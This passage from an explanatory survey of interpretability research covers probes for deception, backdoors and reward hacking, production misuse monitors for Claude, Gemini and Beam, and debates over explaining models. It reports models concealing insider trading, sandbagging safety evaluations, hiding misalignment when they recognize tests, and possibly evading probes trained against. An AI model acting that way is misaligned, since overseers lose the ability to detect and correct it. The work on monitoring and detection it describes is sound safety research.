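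Anthropic warns that training the backdoor into the model may have made the signal so large, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might lack it. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) also suggests that backdoored models may be too simple a test. The post *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* points to a later paper in which simple probes did not generalize to deception that nobody had intended. The experiment is good evidence that a probe can find a planted backdoor without information about its trigger, but weak evidence that probes can detect any other kind of deception.

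*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* moves closer to realistic cases. One version of its probes was trained on simple instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on short role-playing scenarios. In tests where Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. More recently, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result.

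### Monitors for real traffic

AI companies now use probes to look for misuse. The main attraction is that probes add little computation, because the model has already computed the vectors they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model that reads the same text takes about 8 billion. In an earlier Anthropic test, linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the monitored model.

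The training data raise a problem that probes for grammar don't have. A label such as "harmful" covers a whole exchange, which may begin innocently. If every token had to match the label, the probe would learn to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by the probe's own score z there:

weight of token t = exp(z_t) / Σ over all tokens of exp(z)

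If three tokens score −3, −3 and 2, the third gets 98.7 percent of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the weighting concentrates the penalty on the highest score, the one that would cause a false alarm. During training, the scores are also averaged over 16 neighboring tokens so that a single odd token does not set off the alarm.

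In the finished system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to flag it for refusal. In a trial alongside the live service, on a month of real traffic from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Refusing every exchange the probe passed on would have produced about a hundred times as many refusals. The system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a large classifier on every exchange.

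Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. The attackers found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Besides saving compute, the probe improved detection. Its errors overlapped less with the classifier's than a second classifier's errors did, so combining the probe and the classifier caught attacks that either one missed.

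How badly a probe can do on unfamiliar data is clearest from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly on short prompts, and tested them on several other kinds. The figures below are percentages, and lower is better in every row:

| | Linear probe, average over tokens | Linear probe, highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
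|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 13.55 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41 | 16.78 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69 | 11.37 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32 | 5.41 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
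| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56 | 14.15 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The first probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages scores over all the tokens. If 50 tokens score +6 and the other 899,950 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. A probe that takes the highest running average instead finds the attack, but it flagged 13.55 percent of ordinary long prompts because a long prompt has many more chances for a false alarm. The selected probe, which is nonlinear, computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Its rates of missed attacks and false alarms were both tolerable, even though it was trained without long prompts. Another probe trained on long prompts also worked, but training it took 22 times the resources.

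The selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on Kramár and colleagues' overall measure, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This measure counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Sending the roughly 8 percent of prompts with middling probe scores to Gemini gave a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty is wide. Google drew on these findings for the probes it put into use on Gemini. Determined attackers remain a problem, as the last row of the table shows.

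The most detailed recent figures come from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Reflection AI. The researchers trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on the company's model Beam. The probe updates a small memory at each token, so its score can depend on earlier tokens. The researchers divided long sessions, in which the model used tools and ran code, into chunks such as a single request or action. A language model labeled each chunk as harmful or harmless, and the training data included more than a million of these labels.

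At a threshold meant to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44 percent of harmless test sessions. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7 percent of the harmful chunks. The two differed mainly in locating harm within a session, since the probe caught 94.1 percent of the sessions that contained any harm and Kimi K3 caught 92.6 percent. The probe also had specialized training, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt. A stricter threshold, meant to flag 1 percent of harmless sessions, reduced the share of harmful chunks the probe caught to 65 percent.

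Alfano and colleagues also tested on other data without changing the thresholds. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56 percent and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03 percent, though Kimi K3 judged whole sessions while the probe scored each token. On isolated requests, which were unlike the probe's training data, the language models did better than the probe whenever false alarms had to be rare. The probe also reduced the estimated success rate of recorded attacks on Beam from 8.27 to 0.56 percent, but the attacking system had never been run against the probe and so could not adapt to it.

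Monitoring adds overhead even when probes need little arithmetic. With 64 simultaneous users, Beam's output fell by 4.8 percent when the probe shared a processor with the model, and by 0.6 percent when the probe had an extra processor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's internal monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors. That figure covers the whole system, in which probes check every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of computation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) labels the probes "Layer 0", below a reviewing model, two stages of automated investigation and a human response.

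OpenAI's monitors look for misbehavior by the model itself, which is a harder target than a user's request. Alfano and colleagues consider it an open question whether their probe would work on a model that tried to evade it, especially if developers also used the probe's scores in training.

### Asking the model instead

Asking a model directly is a natural baseline for a probe, because it requires neither access to the model's vectors nor labeled examples. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B after training it to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training never stated the rule. One version used corrected recipes as examples, and another rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out.

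The probes read the vector at the end of the prompt and predicted, for each ingredient, whether the coming recipe would omit it. For comparison, Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common outcome for that ingredient | 77.4% |
| Best linear probe | 81.6% |
| Best probe with a hidden layer | 83.8% |
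| The model's own answer | 87.8% |

The model could say what it would cook with, but it did far worse when asked to name the ingredients it avoids. Before training it named 0.48 of the five on average, and afterward 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method. Adding 20 examples of correct self-descriptions to the training did not help.

These percentages may have little to do with the ban. A recipe for Scandinavian salmon omits soy sauce with or without a ban, so a probe can do well by recognizing the dish. Nearly all of the best probe's advantage over guessing came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between dishes. Agarwal reports that the trained models left out all five ingredients in about nine recipes out of ten, but in the data for the probes, garlic was missing from only 19 percent of recipes. These figures can't both describe the same model on the same prompts, so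 the comparison may have used a model that hadn't learned the ban.

Even so, the study suggests that anyone who proposes a probe to predict a model's behavior should first ask the model what it would do in that particular case, since a question about its general rules may get a much worse answer. If the answer is as accurate as the probe, the probe adds little. This rule fails when the model may have been trained to conceal something, because its answers then need checking too. With the backdoored models, for example, a probe is worth using even if it is no more accurate than an honest answer would be.

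*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses "prompted probing", which combines asking the model a question with applying a probe to its vectors. It cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which a similar method detected deception well, often better than methods that used only the text.

### Structural probes as scientific instruments

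Structural probes have been useful to researchers but have little practical use. Anyone who needs a sentence's grammatical tree can get a better one from a parser, as the comparison on multilingual BERT showed. The misuse monitors for Claude, Gemini and Beam predict a single score, which doesn't require a tree.

In linguistics, the probes have let researchers compare theories of grammar with what a network learns from text alone. Two such results are the shared map for many languages and the separate clusters for adjectives before and after the noun. Linguists can use these results to decide where to look for distinctions that the standard trees leave out, but they would still need evidence from speakers to establish those distinctions for human language.

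The method also works on program code. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) recovered the syntax trees of short programs from the vectors of five pretrained models, mostly from the middle layers. A programming language's own parser already produces these trees exactly, so the probe isn't needed to find them, but researchers can check its results without the disputes over correct trees that arise in English. A more promising practical use may be with AI agents' tool calls, where a probe could help trace which earlier result a later action relied on, though this is still some way from a tool that an engineer would use.

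## Where do these methods stand in interpretability research?

Importance scores and probes are two of many ways to explain a neural network. Their place in surveys of the field depends on whether the survey groups methods by the kind of explanation they produce or by the strength of the evidence.

### Maps of the field

When Hase and Shen reviewed 70 papers in 2021, they sorted most methods by what they produce. They called their categories ad hoc. The main families are:

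| Family | What researchers do | Example for "The cat that the dogs chased" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Score each part of the input | "Cat" gets a high score |
| Interpretation of representations and weights | Look for concepts in the model's vectors, neurons or weights | The vector at "chased" encodes a singular subject |
| Counterfactuals | Find a changed input that gives a different output | With "cats", the model prefers "sleep" |
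| Explanation by example | Show similar or typical cases | "The boy that the girls saw" also gets a singular verb |
| Influential training data | Find the training texts that affected a prediction most | Texts in which a clause separates subject and verb |
| Natural-language explanations | Have a model give reasons in words | "The subject is singular" |
| More easily interpreted models | Build a model so that people can follow part of its computation | A model with a labeled unit for grammatical number |

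Probes, structural probes and sparse autoencoders are all ways to interpret a model's representations. Among such methods, Hase and Shen were most enthusiastic about those that match vectors to clear human concepts. They thought that once researchers knew which concepts a model represents, they could work out how it uses them.

Methods from different families can serve the same purpose, but researchers seldom compare them. For example, someone looking for a model's bugs could use importance scores or counterfactuals. Hase and Shen argued that any paper proposing a debugging method should also compare it with CheckList, a simple way to test a model on many small prepared cases. Such comparisons need studies with expert users, which cost far more than automatic tests of importance scores.

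In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues order methods from correlational to causal. Behavioral tests are at the correlational end because they record only what a model does. Importance scores and probes are in the middle because they locate relevant information in the input or the vectors. Mechanistic analysis is at the causal end because researchers change a model's internals to find out how it produces a behavior. It supports the strongest claims but takes the most computation and researchers' time, so Barez and colleagues recommend it where less demanding methods can't give the answer. For example, behavioral tests can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though they can confirm that it has one.

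Tracing a behavior to training data skips the model's internal computation, so it does not fit on this scale. Barez and colleagues include it because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis, as they did when investigating Claude's unexpected replies in Russian.

### Separate research communities

Hase and Shen noticed that papers at machine-learning, language-processing and computer-vision conferences often didn't cite very similar methods from the other two areas. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain how this separation came about and also describe another community that grew out of AI safety.

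Natural language processing researchers began publishing analyses of the linguistic structure in neural networks around 2016. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a track for this work. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical trees come from this community, whose members still use linguistics more than other interpretability researchers do.

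Saliency maps were the usual method for interpreting models in computer vision, but they had become controversial by 2020 after tests such as those with randomized weights. That year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his own work on image models from saliency maps. His approach was new in computer vision, but when he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, others had already been studying neurons, attention and vectors there for years.

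Many of the newcomers who followed them worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous abilities. As a result, many language-processing researchers didn't know about this work, and the newcomers often didn't know about theirs.

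As a result, researchers repeated some earlier work and sometimes credited the wrong people for it. One popular guide attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classified the technique as mechanistic but the paper as non-mechanistic. Critics now ask researchers to support claims about sparse autoencoders with interventions, as they did earlier for claims about probes.

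Saphra and Wiegreffe tell this history largely from the perspective of language-processing researchers. Wiegreffe co-wrote the reply to Jain and Wallace on attention weights. But the two also credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity.

### What does "mechanistic" mean?

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word. Whether a structural probe counts as mechanistic depends on which one a speaker has in mind:

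| Use of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Does Hewitt and Manning's probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any description of a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that formed around Olah's research and AI safety | No |
| Broad cultural | All research on AI interpretability | Yes |

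Some researchers want a stricter technical definition of "mechanistic". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to be falsifiable and to cover the process from beginning to end. Most early mechanistic work would fail that test, and Saphra and Wiegreffe make the same point about similar proposals.

The label "mechanistic" also affects careers, because charities concerned with AI risk have given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability and students ask to work on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this is partly why natural language processing researchers adopted the term for work they were already doing. So a reader can't infer from the label how strong a paper's evidence is.

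Barez and colleagues use something close to the narrow technical meaning, with two criteria. An analysis has to deal with the model's internals, and it has to support causal claims through interventions. Applied to the methods discussed so far, the criteria give these results:

| Method | Does it study the model's internals? | Does it test cause and effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes, for input words |
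| Integrated gradients | Only to calculate scores for the input | Not directly |
| Ordinary probe | Yes | No |
| Structural probe | Yes | No |
| Probe followed by erasure, reversal or patching | Yes | Yes |

As the table shows, ranking these methods on a single scale from correlational to causal has a weakness. Leave-one-out deletes "cat" and runs the model again, so it provides causal evidence, but only about the input. A probe examines the model's internal representations, which a mechanistic explanation must describe, but doesn't alter them. Each method lacks something the other has, so neither is simply closer to a mechanistic explanation.

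Meeting both criteria isn't enough to explain a behavior either. Barez and colleagues point out that changing a behavior through an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it. When Tucker and colleagues altered the tree in BERT's vectors, the verb changed. This showed that the vectors mattered, but not which later parts of BERT used them.

### How circuit research reuses the older methods

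Circuit research tries to identify the parts of a neural network. Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* describes three kinds of object: features, such as a neuron that detects curves; weights, which connect features; and circuits, which are combinations of the two. In one image model, a car detector combines signals for wheels in the lower part of the picture with other signals.

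A well-known language example is the induction head, which helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B". One attention head finds an earlier "A", and others attend to the token after it. In a larger model, Anthropic's researchers found a circuit for naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "Dallas" activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin.

To find the circuit that chooses "sleeps", a researcher could patch one component at a time. The model processes "The cat that the dogs chased", but one attention head's output comes from "The cats that the dogs chased". If the preference for "sleeps" falls, that head probably helps to carry the subject's number. Testing every component this way takes many runs, so researchers often use a gradient to estimate the effects first:

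estimated effect = (output for "cats" − output for "cat") · gradient of f

f is again the log-probability of "sleeps" minus that of "sleep". If the head's output is (1, 2) for "cat" and (−1, 2) for "cats", and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1), the estimate is −2 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.1 = −0.8. This calculation is gradient times input, except that it uses a vector inside the model instead of the input, takes the "cats" sentence as the baseline and reverses the sign. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the components. Like other gradient methods, the estimate can miss an effect where the slope is flat, so researchers still need to patch the most promising components.

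Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that mechanistic researchers have thus adopted a kind of method that the term "mechanistic" was meant to exclude. Mechanistic researchers also use probes. A probe can suggest which direction encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and at which layer that information reaches "chased". This helps the researcher decide where to patch and what to change.

According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, so behavior that develops over a long response remains hard to analyze. A circuit may also be only one of several mechanisms behind a behavior.

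### Why safety researchers want transparency

Hase and Shen summarize four reasons that Olah gave in 2019:

- Developers could check a finished model for problems before releasing it.
- Understanding how models work could help people design better ones.
- Interpretability could reveal errors during training, as they arise.
- People could use a model as a "microscope" for learning about the world and keep the decisions for themselves.

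Olah also expected larger models to be easier to interpret because they would express concepts more clearly. He accepted that interpretability would probably speed up progress in AI capabilities.

There is some evidence that interpretability has helped people design better models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, gives the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new attribution method to find one of the best image classifiers of its time. It also credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers.

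Feedback during training is riskier. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may have become honest, or its vectors may have changed so that the probe misses the deception. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger (2022) calls for tools that still give correct answers after developers have trained against them. When he wrote, there had been almost no progress on such tools.

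Hubinger also separates understanding some part of a model from the harder task of checking a claim about the whole model. Finding the subject's number at "chased" only requires understanding a part. Safety often depends on claims about the whole model, such as that it has no hidden goal, and failing to find one with probes is only weak evidence that none exists.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known public case for this research in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that many of the dangers of AI come from people's inability to see why models act as they do. In his view, the debate about deceptive AI had become polarized partly because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" having deceitful thoughts. He also mentions more ordinary problems, such as mortgage lenders being unable to use opaque models because they legally have to explain their decisions.

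Amodei compared the goal of interpretability research to an MRI scan that would find most of a model's problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed to reach it by 2027. But its researchers had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He worried that AI would become extremely powerful before the tools were ready.

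### Complete explanations or tools that work?

Researchers disagree about whether safety requires a complete explanation of how a model works. Barez and colleagues call the search for a complete explanation "ambitious" interpretability, and they call work on specific tasks "pragmatic" interpretability. They list four other orientations: studying how abilities develop during training, using training to predict and shape later behavior, teaching models to explain themselves, and automating the analysis.

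In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team argued that research can easily seem successful while achieving little, and that only a concrete task with a measurable result guards against this. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to rebuild vectors more accurately from a few features. Nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be, so the team learned little from better scores. It learned more from practical tests, such as comparing probes on unfamiliar data. The team had expected probes that used a few readable features to do better than ordinary probes, but mostly they didn't.

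The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's vectors. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. The researchers understood little of what happened inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The 8 percent isn't necessarily the model's true rate, because subtracting a direction can have side effects, which the DeepMind team identifies as a central difficulty with such experiments.

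The team recommends starting with prompting, steering, probes and the model's written reasoning, and using more complex methods only when these fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

Critics worry that researchers will choose tasks that are too easy. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that pragmatism can become an excuse for claiming success on such tasks without asking whether the result holds elsewhere. The DeepMind team acknowledges the danger and gives the example of a lie detector that could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception because it recognizes only explicit thoughts about lying.

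*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge when it will stop working. Future models will probably differ from current ones, so a method that works today may fail without warning. Understanding should also help when two explanations predict the same behavior, such as when a model could be either honest or pretending to be.

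As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for tasks of similar difficulty. The first, from 2022, included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. It didn't cover the feed-forward parts of the model. The newer circuit needs only about six channels and neurons, and replacing everything outside it with average values from the training text leaves the behavior intact.

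The comparison favors the newer work because its researchers trained a new model with few connections instead of explaining an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and adds that neurons outside the chosen circuits are usually much harder to interpret. He also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. One respondent to his essay objects that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, so a hidden part could always invalidate an explanation. Another defends the ambitious goal, arguing that acting on a simple signal may teach models to hide it.

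Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued complete explanations of models but has since moved toward work with immediate uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives several reasons. Developers now have to investigate real cases of misbehavior, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Less informative reasoning makes monitors that read a model's vectors more valuable, even if no one can explain the whole model.

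The ambitious side gained new evidence at about the same time. Many researchers had given up on reading individual neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. The most famous example, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread such neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99 to 100 percent were.

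Two studies from November extend the argument to language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that short descriptions can predict when neurons are active. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

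Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

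*Media Monitor* also reports two skeptical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. The November studies partly address Potts's criticism, since they measure the claim in language models, and Shone and Dunlap did their work at Anthropic, not at Cammarata's company, Goodfire. The studies do less to address Hilton's point, because knowing what single neurons add doesn't explain how thousands of them work together. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.
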